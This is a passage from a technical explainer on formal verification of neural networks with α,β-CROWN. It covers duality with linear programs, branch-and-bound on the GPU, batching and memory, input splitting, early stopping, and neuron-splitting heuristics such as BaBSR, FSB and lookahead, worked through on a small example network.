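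This LP has a dual, in which every constraint gets a multiplier. Theorem 3.2 of the β-CROWN paper shows that the dual's objective is the same expression as g(β), with β as the multipliers for the split constraints. By strong duality, the LP and its dual have the same optimal value, so β-CROWN returns exactly the LP optimum if α and β are optimal and the hidden-layer bounds are fixed (Corollary 3.2.1). Salman and colleagues had found the same connection for networks without splits, where every β is 0.

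Most of the dual's variables need no search, because the multipliers for the equations between layers are the coefficients that CROWN computes in a single backward pass. Only α and β remain free. For an unstable neuron whose output y has a positive coefficient ν, the LP has two lower constraints, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. Their multipliers must add up to ν, and α is the fraction of ν that goes to y ≥ z, so it lies between 0 and 1.

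Neuron b shows how α and β are related. Its coefficient is 2 and its best slope before the split was 0.25, so the constraint y ≥ z had a multiplier of 0.5 and y ≥ 0 had a multiplier of 1.5. These are the two values of β we found after the split. In the branch where b is at least 0, y equals z, so y ≥ 0 becomes the split constraint z ≥ 0, with the same multiplier of 1.5. In the other branch, y is 0, so y ≥ z becomes z ≤ 0, with the same multiplier of 0.5. Some choice of β can therefore always match the bound from the old slope, and a split never loosens the bound if the multipliers are optimal.

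It also explains why splitting b gained nothing here. The LP's solution before the split was at x = 0.5, where ReLU(b) already had its correct value of 0, so there was no error at b for the split to remove. In the two branches the LP minimises 1.5x - 0.9 over x ≥ 0.5 and 0.1 - 0.5x over x ≤ 0.5. Both optima are -0.15, as the corollary requires.

As with α-CROWN, either method can still give a tighter final bound if its hidden-layer bounds are tighter. By the corollary, replacing the solver does not itself loosen the bound, provided the tuning reaches the optimum. The multipliers can also handle constraints other than splits. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) uses the same kind of bound, valid for every α and every non-negative multiplier, for constraints that link several neurons.

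### Subproblems that contain no inputs

*Fast and Complete* still needed an LP solver because of contradictory splits. In the small network, the search got stuck on the empty branch where a is negative and b is at least 0, with the line 2x - 0.4 giving a bound of -2.4.

Now give both constraints the same multiplier t. The condition on a contributes +ta and the condition on b contributes -tb, so together they add

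t·x - t(x - 0.5) = 0.5t.

The x terms cancel, leaving a bound of -2.4 + 0.5t, which grows without limit as t increases. It is 2.6 at t = 10 and 497.6 at t = 1,000. Since f never exceeds 0.6 for x between -1 and 1, a correct lower bound above 0.6 means that the branch contains no inputs.

Duality theory guarantees that this works in general. If an LP is infeasible, its dual is either infeasible or unbounded. Here the dual is always feasible, because β = 0 is allowed, so an infeasible LP must have an unbounded dual. Some direction in the space of multipliers then raises the bound without limit.

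The verifier discards any subproblem whose bound is above 0, so it doesn't need a separate test for empty subproblems. A bound growing toward infinity eventually passes 0, which in the example happens just after t = 4.8. Unequal multipliers raise the bound above 0 sooner. With 2 for b and 0 for a, the line is flat at 0.6, and the search can drop the branch without establishing that it is empty.

The same arithmetic has long been used outside neural networks. By Farkas's lemma, a system of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some non-negative combination of them gives a contradiction. For example, adding x ≤ 0 and 0.5 - x ≤ 0, each with multiplier 1, gives 0.5 ≤ 0, so no x satisfies both. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) gives a similar example where multipliers of 1 on three inequalities justify discarding a subproblem. Some verifiers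 save the multipliers for every leaf of the search tree. The tree and multipliers together form a proof that another program can check, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes.

Optimizing the multipliers can rule out an empty branch only if its relaxation is also empty. The input to the second-layer neuron from before, h = ReLU(a) - ReLU(b) + 0.1, has a true range of 0.1 to 0.6, so a branch that requires h < 0 is empty. But at x = 0 the triangle for b allows ReLU(b) to be 0.25, which makes h equal to -0.15. The relaxed subproblem therefore has a solution, and its bound stays finite for every β. Once the search also splits b, both new subproblems contradict h < 0, because h is at least 0.6 in one and at least 0.1 in the other.

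### Completeness without an LP solver

Wang and colleagues conclude, in their Theorem 3.3, that β-CROWN with branch-and-bound on ReLU neurons is sound and complete. Soundness is immediate, since every bound is valid. Completeness depends on the fully split subproblems at the ends of the search tree, where the LP is exact. No slopes are left to tune there, and g is a concave function of β alone. Maximising it has one of two outcomes:

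- The branch contains inputs, and the best bound is the true minimum of f over them (counting the boundary). This settles whether the branch contains a violation.
- The branch is empty, and the bound rises past 0, so the search discards it.

The argument needs the optimisation to converge only at this point. A fixed number of gradient steps could stop short of the true minimum in a fully split subproblem, or leave the bound of an empty one below 0, with nothing further to split. Wang and colleagues point out that, because the problem is concave at this stage, gradient ascent with a line search (choosing each step's length by trying several) guarantees convergence. They add that in most real cases the verifier either finishes or runs out of time long before it has split every unstable neuron. Few runs therefore reach the limit the theorem describes. Its practical value is that the verifier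 no longer has to call an LP solver at intervals to rule out empty branches.

α,β-CROWN hasn't given up solvers altogether. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition version also uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks, and that certain benchmarks require a licence for Gurobi, a commercial solver.

### What a limited number of steps costs

The equality with the LP holds for the best α and β, but the verifier usually stops before finding them. Wang and colleagues used 20 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient ascent that adjusts the step size for each variable, on each batch of subproblems. The current default is up to 50 steps on each subproblem during the search, according to MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the documentation of a MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN. The step size starts at 0.05 for β and 0.01 for α, and shrinks by 2% after every step.

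These numbers make a visible difference even in the small network. In the branch where b is at least 0, the gradient with respect to β is constant until β reaches 1.5, and with a constant gradient Adam moves by exactly the step size each time. Starting from 0, β reaches about 0.83 after 20 steps, which gives a bound of about -1.15. It passes 1.5 only at step 46. A verifier that stopped after 20 steps would be a full unit below the LP optimum, and it would do better to keep the parent's bound of -0.15. (Neuron b has an unusually large coefficient compared with the other numbers in this network, so the example is a harsh one.)

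Inheriting multipliers recovers much of this loss. A new subproblem has all of its parent's split constraints plus one more, so it can start from the parent's α and β, with the new multiplier set to 0. This starting point is sound because any non-negative β gives a valid bound. For example, if the search has reached β = 1.5 for b and then splits a in the same branch, the new subproblem starts with β = 1.5 for b and β = 0 for a.

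| Subproblem, with b ≥ 0 | Bound with all β = 0 | Bound with inherited β | Steps until the inherited bound is above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≥ 0 | -1.4 | -0.15 | 7 |
| a < 0 (empty) | -2.4 | -0.15 | 3 |

The work done on a parent problem carries over to its subproblems, so a long chain of splits amounts to one long optimisation, with a new constraint added every few dozen steps. This step count assumes the default step sizes.

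auto_LiRPA's documentation page *Bound Options* describes a default setting that keeps the α, β and bounds from the best step instead of the last one, so overshooting in a later step doesn't worsen the final result. By default, the library starts recording the best result only in the second half of the run. The optimisation can also stop early, after 10 steps without improvement.

It is harder to tell how much tightness is lost on real networks. In one test, Wang and colleagues compared tuned bounds with an exact LP solver on seven image classifiers, before any splits, and both methods verified the same share of images on each. This is reassuring about α, but the share verified is a coarse measure, since two methods can verify the same images with quite different bounds. The test also doesn't cover subproblems deep in the search, where there are many multipliers to tune in few steps.

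A loose bound at one subproblem never causes a wrong answer, but it can lead to an extra split, or to many if bounds are loose throughout the tree. The right number of steps therefore depends on whether computing time is better spent on more steps or more splits. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), which works with a different dual of the same kind, takes this approach. The bound rises steeply over the first steps and then flattens, so a simple rule is to stop when the improvement slows. But splits also bring smaller gains deeper in the tree. The verifier in that work therefore keeps a running average of how much each split has recently improved the bound, and it switches to more steps per subproblem when they are expected to bring a larger improvement for the time they take.

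With a single constraint, the bound is made of straight pieces in β, like the tent in the example, so its peak must be at one of the corners. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) computes the corners directly and picks the one where the slope changes sign, which gives the exact optimum without a solver or gradient steps. In the first branch of the example, the only corner is where the coefficient 1.5 - β reaches 0, so this method would go straight to β = 1.5. With several constraints, the corners depend on one another, and the method improves one multiplier at a time.

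## What happens on the GPU between the question and the answer?

α,β-CROWN tries its quickest methods first and starts branch-and-bound only if they leave the query open. In the usual order, which Li and colleagues describe for control problems, an attack looks for a violating input, bound propagation then tries to prove the property without any splits, and the search comes last. For small networks, the tool can also call a mixed-integer solver.

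| Stage | Answers it can give | When the tool skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | violated | the settings postpone it or switch it off |
| CROWN, then α-CROWN | verified | the attack succeeded, or the settings go straight to the search |
| Mixed-integer solver | verified or violated | the network is too large for it |
| Branch-and-bound | verified, violated, or unknown at the time limit | an earlier stage gave the answer |

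### Reading the query

In the annual competition, verifiers receive the network in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained networks, and the property as a VNN-LIB file. The VNN-LIB file specifies the property by describing its counterexamples. For the cat photograph, it gives the allowed range of every pixel and the condition that some other label scores at least as high as "cat". The property holds if no input fits this description, as Ladner and colleagues explain.

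A classifier with ten labels gives nine functions f, one for each wrong label, and all nine must stay above 0. α,β-CROWN handles an "and" like this by giving each function its own entry in the pool of open subproblems. An "or" needs only one alternative to hold, so the tool bounds all the alternatives together and discards a subproblem as soon as one bound is above 0. Splitting can therefore prove an "or" even when different alternatives hold in different parts of the region and none holds everywhere.

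Control engineers often need an "or" in the property they verify because the tool accepts only boxes as input regions. When a condition has to hold inside a region of another shape, such as an ellipse, Li and colleagues put a box around the region and verify that every point in the box either lies outside the region or satisfies the condition.

### The attack

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from random inputs, moves each one in the direction that lowers f, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the region. MathWorks documents defaults of 64 starting points, 100 steps, and a step size of one eighth of the region's width. The attack stops as soon as it finds a violation.

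In the small network, f is flat for negative x, so points that start there never move, which is one reason to use many starting points. Points that start above 0 move towards x = 0.5, where f is 0.1, so the attack finds no violation.

When a violation exists, the attack often finds it. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports a test of α,β-CROWN on four sets of image queries, with networks of 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. The initial attack settled every violated instance, so the search only had to deal with properties that held or remained undecided. In control problems, Li and colleagues also attack the subproblems during the search, since counterexamples can be easier to find in a smaller box. (Rounding errors can make a borderline counterexample invalid, so the competition organisers run the network again on each one.)

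### Bounds before any split

If the attack fails, the tool runs CROWN and then α-CROWN, which takes 100 tuning steps by default. In the small network, these give bounds of -0.4 and -0.15, so the query is still undecided. The search can then start from the hidden-layer bounds computed here.

In one MathWorks example, these first stages settled most of the properties with branch-and-bound switched off. The example uses 20 images of handwritten digits and allows each pixel to change by up to 0.01. The attack and plain CROWN found 13 properties violated and 4 verified, leaving 3 undecided.

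For small networks, a mixed-integer program (MIP) is an alternative to splitting neurons on the GPU. It gives each unstable neuron a variable s that must be 0 or 1, and adds two constraints to y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z:

- y ≤ us
- y ≤ z - l(1 - s)

Setting s to 1 forces y = z, and setting it to 0 forces y = 0, so the program describes the ReLU exactly. If s could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would reduce to the triangle. Tighter values of l and u therefore help the solver too, which is why α,β-CROWN gives the solver the hidden-layer bounds from α-CROWN. On the small network, the solver would return the true minimum of 0.1.

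The solver can also compute hidden-layer bounds and leave the rest to branch-and-bound. Wang and colleagues did this for small fully connected digit classifiers, giving the solver 16 processor threads and 80% of the time budget. They found the method impractical for much larger networks. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) tested α,β-CROWN on two such small networks with a ten-minute limit per query, and the solver ran for the first four minutes.

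### Many subproblems in one matrix

The search uses the batched loop from *Fast and Complete*, which takes subproblems from a pool, splits and bounds them together, and returns the unproved ones to the pool. Each subproblem is a small record that contains:

- the neurons split so far, and the direction of each split
- the lower and upper limits l and u of the hidden neurons
- the slopes α and multipliers β
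- the best lower bound on f

The program creates the two halves by copying the parent's record twice, including its tuned α and β. In each copy, it changes l or u for the split neuron and adds a new β of 0.

The program then stacks the records into a matrix with one row per subproblem. Splitting neuron b in the small network gives a batch with two rows.

| Subproblem | Limits for b | Coefficients of a and b | Coefficient of x |
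|---|---|---|---|
| b ≥ 0 | 0 and 0.5 | -0.5 and 2 - β | 1.5 - β |
| b < 0 | -1.5 and 0 | -0.5 and β | β - 0.5 |

Each row has its own β. Both rows use the same weights, so a single matrix product computes the fourth column from the third. A batch of a thousand subproblems has a thousand rows, but this step is still a single product with the same weights.

Tuning also works on the whole batch at once. By default, the program adds up the lower bounds of all the subproblems and computes the gradient of the sum. Each bound depends only on the α and β in its own row, so this one computation gives every subproblem the correct gradient to update its α and β.

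If the search on the small network splits b first and then a, it finishes after two rounds.

| Round | Subproblems bounded | Best lower bounds | Left in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | -0.15 | 1 |
| 1, split b | 2 | -0.15, -0.15 | 2 |
| 2, split a | 4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, and one that grows without limit | 0 |

The last of these bounds is for the empty branch, where a is negative and b is at least 0. If the verifier had split on a first, it would have finished the proof after one round.

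Each bound also gives the verifier a candidate counterexample, an input in the box where the linear function below f is lowest. The verifier can run the real network on that input to check it. For example, the line 0.1 - 0.5x is lowest at x = 1, but f is 0.6 there, so this candidate is not a violation. Candidates don't have to satisfy the splits, because any input in the original box with f at or below 0 refutes the property.

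The search can also end without an answer, when it reaches the time limit or when the pool outgrows the available memory.

### Filling the batch

Verifiers take subproblems from the pool in different orders. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), which describes an extension of α,β-CROWN, uses breadth-first order, finishing one level of the tree before starting the next. Li and colleagues' algorithm for input splitting takes the newest subproblems first, which tends to keep the pool smaller. The order has little effect on the total work if the property holds, since the search has to discard every subproblem anyway, but it matters more if there is a violation to find.

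The search starts with only one subproblem, so most of the GPU is idle at first. Even if the search discards nothing, it takes ten rounds of splitting to produce 1,024 subproblems.

Wang and colleagues' results show the difference between a full batch and a nearly empty one. On one set of 100 image queries, an LP-based verifier averaged 1,021 branches in 2,368 seconds, about one every two seconds. With the same rule for choosing neurons, their GPU verifier averaged about 510,000 branches in 226 seconds, more than 2,000 per second, though the two verifiers ran on different hardware. On a deeper network with easier queries and a better splitting rule, the GPU verifier needed only 41 branches on average but still took 5.7 seconds. The tree was usually too small to fill one batch of 1,024.

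### Batch size, steps and memory

The best batch size is usually close to the largest that fits in memory, which varies greatly between networks. On a GPU with 24 GB of memory, Wang and colleagues used the following batch sizes for classifiers of small colour photographs.

| Network | Batch size |
|---|---|
| Two convolutional layers, 2,048 values passed to the next layer | 4,096 |
| Two convolutional layers, 8,192 values passed to the next layer | 256 |
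| Four convolutional layers | 10 |
| Residual network | 8 |

The layer sizes don't fully determine the limit, possibly because networks of the same size can have very different numbers of unstable neurons. A digit classifier with almost the same layers as the third network used a batch size of 1,024. MathWorks lists a conservative default batch size of 64.

The slopes can take up a lot of memory. Suppose a network has four hidden layers of 1,000 unstable neurons each, and every hidden-layer bound has its own slopes for all earlier layers. That makes 12 million slopes, or 48 MB, for a single subproblem, and 49 GB for a batch of 1,024. Wang and colleagues let all neurons in a layer share one set of slopes, which makes the bounds somewhat looser but reduces the number of slopes per subproblem to 12,000 and the memory for the whole batch to about 49 MB. For most of their networks, they also computed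 the hidden-layer bounds only once, before the search, and then changed only the bounds of the split neurons.

Additional tuning steps take time but hardly any extra memory, because each step overwrites the previous slopes and multipliers. Doubling the number of steps roughly halves the number of batches the search processes per minute.

A smaller batch uses less memory, but the weights and the matrices used for the relaxation also have to fit on the GPU, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* points out. With a very large model, the GPU can therefore run out of memory even on a single subproblem.

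### When to split the inputs

α,β-CROWN splits neurons by default and has a setting for splitting the input box instead. For input splitting, Li and colleagues run the same loop on a stack of boxes. In each round, the program takes a batch of boxes from the top, cuts every box it can't discard in half along one input, and puts both halves back on the stack.

A box needs only two numbers per input, or ten in total for the collision-avoidance networks. There are no split constraints, so there are no multipliers to tune.

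Input splitting suits problems with few inputs. In an image, halving the range of one pixel barely changes the bounds. Splitting a well-chosen neuron can change them more because its value may depend on many pixels.

A control problem may have only two inputs, such as an angle and a speed, so a few thousand boxes can cover the region finely. The function f often also contains products and sines from the equations of motion. A smaller box tightens the relaxations of all these operations at once, while a neuron split removes the relaxation error of only one neuron.

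No amount of splitting helps if f is exactly 0 somewhere in the region. This happens in stability problems, where an energy-like function has to fall at every step but stays constant once the system is at rest. Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance, one millionth in their example code.

With tighter bounds, the verifier needs fewer cuts. On the small network, interval arithmetic needs five cuts, CROWN with its fixed slope rule needs two (at x = 0 and x = 0.5), and α-CROWN needs one (at x = 0). But α-CROWN takes several passes per box where CROWN takes one, so the method with fewer cuts isn't always faster.

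MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* reproduces the α,β-CROWN team's settings for the collision-avoidance networks. With these settings, the tool skips the initial attack and the separate α-CROWN stage and immediately starts splitting inputs in batches of 1,000, using plain CROWN, the faster method. If the query is still open after 20 seconds, the tool switches to α-CROWN and a different rule for choosing which input to split. After 80 seconds, it also starts looking for counterexamples during the search. The usual order of stages is therefore only a default, and a specialist who knows the networks may change nearly all of it.

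### Choosing settings automatically

MathWorks documents about 50 settings for α,β-CROWN, too many to try in every combination. In automated algorithm configuration, a program runs the verifier on sample queries with different settings and uses the results to decide what to try next. König, van Rijn and Hoos did this for the mixed-integer solvers inside two older verifiers, MIPVerify and Venus. They built a portfolio of several configurations for each and reduced processor time by average factors of up to 4.7 and 10.3.

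Automated configuration can also help choose the bounds. For sigmoid-like activation functions, CROWN normally uses binary search to find the points where its straight-line bounds touch the curve. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) instead uses a configuration program called SMAC to search for the points that give the highest lower bound on the output. Kaulen and Hoos applied automated configuration to α,β-CROWN as a whole in a paper for the 2026 Symposium on AI Verification.

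### Stopping hopeless runs early

Some queries time out even with better settings, and these can use most of the computing time. Kaulen and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on 500 image queries from one competition benchmark, with a limit of ten minutes each. It solved 193, most of them in only a few seconds. The other 307 used about 51 of the 52 GPU hours.

Kaulen and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to predict which runs would time out. Every ten seconds, a random forest (a vote among 200 decision trees) estimates the probability of a timeout from data that include the initial bounds, the result of the attack, the number of open subproblems and the current lower bound. If the probability is above a threshold, the run stops and returns "unknown". A wrong prediction can stop a run that would have found an answer, but it can't make the verifier return a false one.

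The evaluation covered 11 benchmarks and three verifiers, two of which could run only some of the benchmarks. With a threshold of 0.99, the method reduced running time by 64% on average. The following totals are sums of the reported results for α,β-CROWN alone.

| Threshold | GPU hours | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 326 | 5,785 |
| 0.99 | 71 | 5,768 |
| 0.9 | 49 | 5,744 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 5,625 |

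At the strictest threshold, the method saved 78% of the GPU time and lost 17 answers. Ten came from one benchmark on which α,β-CROWN had solved all but one of the 980 queries, so the classifier had almost no timeouts to train on.

For α,β-CROWN, the most useful data were the number of open subproblems, the number already visited and the current lower bound. The number of unstable neurons mattered much less, although it limits the depth of the tree. Kaulen and colleagues suggest this is because the search can't explore the whole tree in ten minutes.

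The totals above leave out the time needed to produce training data, which involves running the training queries to the full time limit. Kaulen and colleagues trained separate classifiers for each verifier and benchmark, using four fifths of the queries to predict the remaining fifth. The method is therefore most useful to someone with many similar queries about the same network, such as a developer measuring its robustness on thousands of images.

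## Which neuron or input should be split next?

On the small network, splitting neuron a completes the proof, while splitting b brings the verifier no closer to one. Before any split, the best bound is -0.15. In the half where a is at least 0, ReLU(a) equals x, so the line below f becomes

f ≥ 0.6 - x + 2α(x - 0.5) = (2α - 1)x + 0.6 - α.

In the half where a is positive, setting b's slope α to 0.5 removes the x term and gives a bound of 0.1. In the half where a is negative, ReLU(a) is 0, and α = 0 gives a bound of 0.6. The verifier has to tune α again for each half, because the old value of 0.25 would give a bound of -0.15 in both.

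| Neuron split | Best bound if it is active | Best bound if it is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| b | -0.15 | -0.15 |

(The bounds for b assume that a keeps its old limits of -1 and 1.)

A bad split makes the verifier do all the remaining work twice, once in each half, so it wastes more time in a larger network. One useless split on every path doubles the size of the tree, and ten make it about a thousand times larger. According to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), an ideal splitting rule minimises the total time spent on bounding, and the number of subproblems is often a good proxy for that time. The rule also has to be fast, since the verifier applies it at every split.

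### BaBSR: a quick estimate for every neuron

The most thorough rule is strong branching, which comes from integer programming. It tries every possible split, bounds both halves and keeps the best split. Bunel and colleagues tested a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLU neurons, for which a single LP takes more than two seconds. If every neuron were unstable, strong branching with LPs would take over five hours to choose one split.

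Bunel and colleagues' own rule, BaBSR, estimates the effect of every split from a single backward pass. The pass gives each neuron's output a coefficient w, using lower and upper lines with the same slope, r = u/(u - l). BaBSR then estimates how a split would change the constant term of the bound, which depends on two things:

- The neuron's input may contain a constant c, such as the -0.5 in b = x - 0.5. It contributes rwc before the split, wc if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive.
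- If w is negative, the upper line adds a penalty to the bound, and either half of the split removes it. For neuron a, this penalty is 0.5.

The score is the size of the lower of the two changes, and BaBSR splits the neuron with the highest score.

| | Neuron a | Neuron b |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient w | -1 | 2 |
| Constant c | 0 | -0.5 |
| Slope r | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Estimated change if active | +0.5 | -0.75 |
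| Estimated change if inactive | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| BaBSR score | 0.5 | 0.75 |

BaBSR therefore picks b, the wrong neuron. The formula ignores the sign of the change, so a predicted loss of 0.75 ranks above a predicted gain of 0.5. It also ignores how the split changes the coefficient of x. Bunel and colleagues argue that the constant terms usually dominate when the weights in each layer have similar sizes, and that a rough estimate is enough. They designed the rule for large convolutional networks, where it can score thousands of neurons in one pass. When all the scores are close to zero, they consider the ranking unreliable and suggest another method, such as a random choice.

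### Filtered smart branching: testing a shortlist

*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* introduced filtered smart branching (FSB), which uses rough scores only to draw up a shortlist.

1. In each layer, pick the neuron with the highest score and the neuron with the largest penalty from its upper line. The score is BaBSR's with one modification: it uses the higher of the two estimated changes instead of the lower.
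2. Bound both halves of each shortlisted split with a fast method that doesn't tune the slopes.
3. Compare the splits by their worse half, and choose the one where that bound is highest.

Each candidate split is judged by its worse half, because the verifier has to prove both halves. The digit classifier with 4,804 neurons has three ReLU layers, so the shortlist has at most six neurons, two per layer. Testing them requires at most twelve bounds, two for each neuron.

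On the small network, the modified score is 0.5 for neuron a and 0.25 for neuron b. Neuron a also has the larger penalty, so it is the only candidate. The test would have rejected b anyway. With untuned slopes, splitting a gives -0.15 and 0.6, while splitting b gives -2.4 and -0.4.

### Better choices or more speed?

Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN with both rules on three CIFAR-10 image classifiers, with 100 queries each and a one-hour limit per query.

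| Network | Rule | Average time | Average branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6 |
| Base | FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3 |
| Wide | BaBSR | 118 s | 217,691 | 3 |
| Wide | FSB | 78 s | 116,913 | 2 |
| Deep | BaBSR | 6.1 s | 205 | 0 |
| Deep | FSB | 5.7 s | 41 | 0 |

On the Base network, FSB cut the average time by almost half, but nearly all of the saving came from a few hard queries. If each timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, BaBSR's six timeouts account for 216 seconds of its 226-second average, and FSB's three account for 108 of its 118. The queries that finished took just under 11 seconds on average with either rule. On the Deep network, where every query finished, FSB needed only a fifth as many branches as BaBSR but took just 7% less time, because these trees were too small to use the GPU fully.

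Computing FSB's extra bounds slows the search. On Base, the verifier processed about 2,250 branches per second with BaBSR and 1,760 with FSB, but FSB's better splitting choices more than made up for the slower rate.

Wang and colleagues also ran FSB on a single processor core, without a GPU. On Base, it averaged only 7,886 branches per query but solved 96 of the 100 queries, two more than BaBSR solved on the GPU with 65 times as many branches. On Wide, BaBSR on the GPU solved one more query than FSB on the processor core. On Deep, FSB visited the same 41 branches on both, but the GPU was eight times faster. Speed therefore matters most on queries with small trees, while on hard queries a better splitting rule can help as much as a GPU. These comparisons rest on differences of one or two queries in a hundred, but the way search trees grow also supports the conclusion. Each useless split doubles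 the work below it, so a verifier that is a hundred times faster can make up for only six or seven useless splits per path.

### Looking two splits ahead

FSB judges a split by its immediate effect, but some splits pay off only in combination with later ones. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, give a general recipe for testing splits further ahead:

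1. Use a fast score to select a fixed number of candidate neurons.
2. For each candidate, simulate the split and compute new bounds in both halves.
3. In each half, let an ordinary rule choose another neuron, and simulate that split too. Continue to a chosen depth.
4. Score the resulting subproblems and combine the scores into one number for the candidate.
5. Undo the simulated splits, then split the candidate with the best score.

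FSB is the special case with a depth of 1, applied at every decision. Davis and colleagues use a depth of 2, but only near the top of the tree, where a good choice benefits the most subproblems. Deeper in the tree, the verifier uses its usual rule.

At depth 2, each candidate requires six rounds of bounding, two for the first split and four for the second. With 15 candidates, one decision takes 90 rounds, compared with 30 at depth 1.

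The combined score favours splits that help both halves. In one version, the verifier counts the neurons that become stable in each half, p and q, and computes the score as pq/(p + q + 1). A split that stabilises nine neurons in one half and one in the other scores about 0.8, while one that stabilises five in each half scores about 2.3. This version gives the two neurons of the small network the same score, because splitting either one stabilises the other in only one half. The version for α,β-CROWN scores improvements in the bounds instead and gives the second split half the weight.

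Davis and colleagues first tested lookahead in Marabou, a verifier that runs on CPUs. They used 10 candidates, looked ahead on the top five levels of the tree and allowed 30 minutes per query. NAP is a set of queries whose input regions are defined by patterns of active neurons, and NN4Sys contains networks used in computer systems. Pseudo-impact is Marabou's splitting rule.

| Benchmark | Queries | Solved with BaBSR | BaBSR and lookahead | Solved with pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact and lookahead |
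|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| Digits, 20 layers of 20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| Digits, 4 layers of 256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| Digits, 6 layers of 256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

The paper's headline figure, up to 57% more solved queries, comes from the increase from 30 to 47 on NAP. Over all six benchmarks, lookahead raised the total by 3% with BaBSR and by 2% with pseudo-impact. The NAP result also depends heavily on the settings. Looking ahead on five levels solved 47 queries, but four, six or eight levels solved only 36, a gain of 20%. (The paper labels this setting "depth", but its main configuration looks two splits ahead on five levels.)

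Lookahead saves time mainly on hard queries. On one easy NAP query, it raised the total time from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, almost all of it spent on simulated splits. On a hard NN4Sys query, the simulations took 7 seconds and cut the total from 538 to 66 seconds. Marabou also reuses some of the simulated bounds as lemmas, extra facts that can shrink the rest of the search.

In α,β-CROWN, the gains were smaller but more consistent. Davis and colleagues used lookahead for the first five rounds of the search and FSB after that. This solved 619 of 1,072 image queries, compared with 617 for FSB alone. The table shows the average time for properties that the search proved.

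| Network | FSB | Lookahead, then FSB |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3 s | 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 residual network | 69.5 s | 64.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 19.1 s | 15.1 s |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 19.8 s | 16.5 s |
| Digits CNN-A-Adv | 14.8 s | 11.5 s |
| TinyImageNet | 26.1 s | 22.7 s |

These averages fell by 8% to 22%. A smaller gain than Marabou's best is unsurprising, because FSB already looks one split ahead. Using lookahead for one, five or ten rounds solved the same number of queries, so much of the benefit may come from the first choice.

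### Rules learned from earlier searches

A verifier can also learn which splits work well. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a graph neural network to imitate strong branching. The model takes the network being verified as its input graph and passes information forwards and backwards along the connections before choosing a neuron. On several convolutional networks, the model cut the number of branches and the running time by about half compared with the best hand-designed rule of the time. A model trained on small networks worked about as well on larger ones.

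FSB, published two years later, needs no training and was strongly competitive with this learned rule. Davis and colleagues add that learned rules tend to depend on the kind of queries they were trained on, which makes them harder to use in a general-purpose tool.

That dependence matters less to someone verifying many properties of one network. *Learning to Split* addresses this case with deep Q-learning from demonstrations, a reinforcement learning method that learns first from recorded decisions and then by trial and error, estimating the long-term value of each choice. The paper reports that verification takes substantially less time and fewer iterations than with modern hand-designed rules. A learned model could also select the candidates for lookahead to simulate.

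### Choosing an input to cut

The simplest rule for input splitting is to halve the longest side of the box. This needs no knowledge of the network, but which side is longest depends on the units, since the same range of angles is numerically much wider in degrees than in radians.

Bunel and colleagues tested a rule that works like strong branching with fast bounds. It tries a split along each input, estimates the bound in both halves and picks the split whose weaker bound is best. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, so trying every split requires computing only ten fast bounds. On 188 properties of these networks, a verifier with this rule solved 98.4% within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.3% in two hours. The choice of input accounted for a significant part of the improvement.

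α,β-CROWN has a rule that needs no extra bounds at all. Bound propagation has already produced a line A·x + C below f, and Li and colleagues choose the input with the largest value of

|Aᵢ|(uᵢ - lᵢ),

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the limits of input i. This is the amount by which the line changes from one side of the box to the other. Suppose the line contains the terms 0.1p + 2q, p has a range of width 4 and q a range of width 1. The longest-side rule cuts p, but the sensitivities are 0.4 and 2, so this rule cuts q. Li and colleagues usually prefer it, although it doesn't guarantee a better result.

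Networks with other activation functions need a different rule for choosing neurons, because BaBSR's formula is designed for ReLUs split at 0. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) describes a verifier that stores a linear bound in terms of the input for every neuron it might split. The verifier estimates the effect of a split by substituting these bounds instead of working back through every earlier layer.

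### Which subproblem comes first

The verifier must also choose which subproblems to work on next. A common rule is to take those with the lowest bounds first, because the bound for the whole query is the lowest bound among its subproblems.

Other orders aim to find violations sooner. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search. It estimates how likely each subproblem is to contain a counterexample and explores the promising branches more deeply. Oliva, the tool from *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), also searches for counterexamples first.

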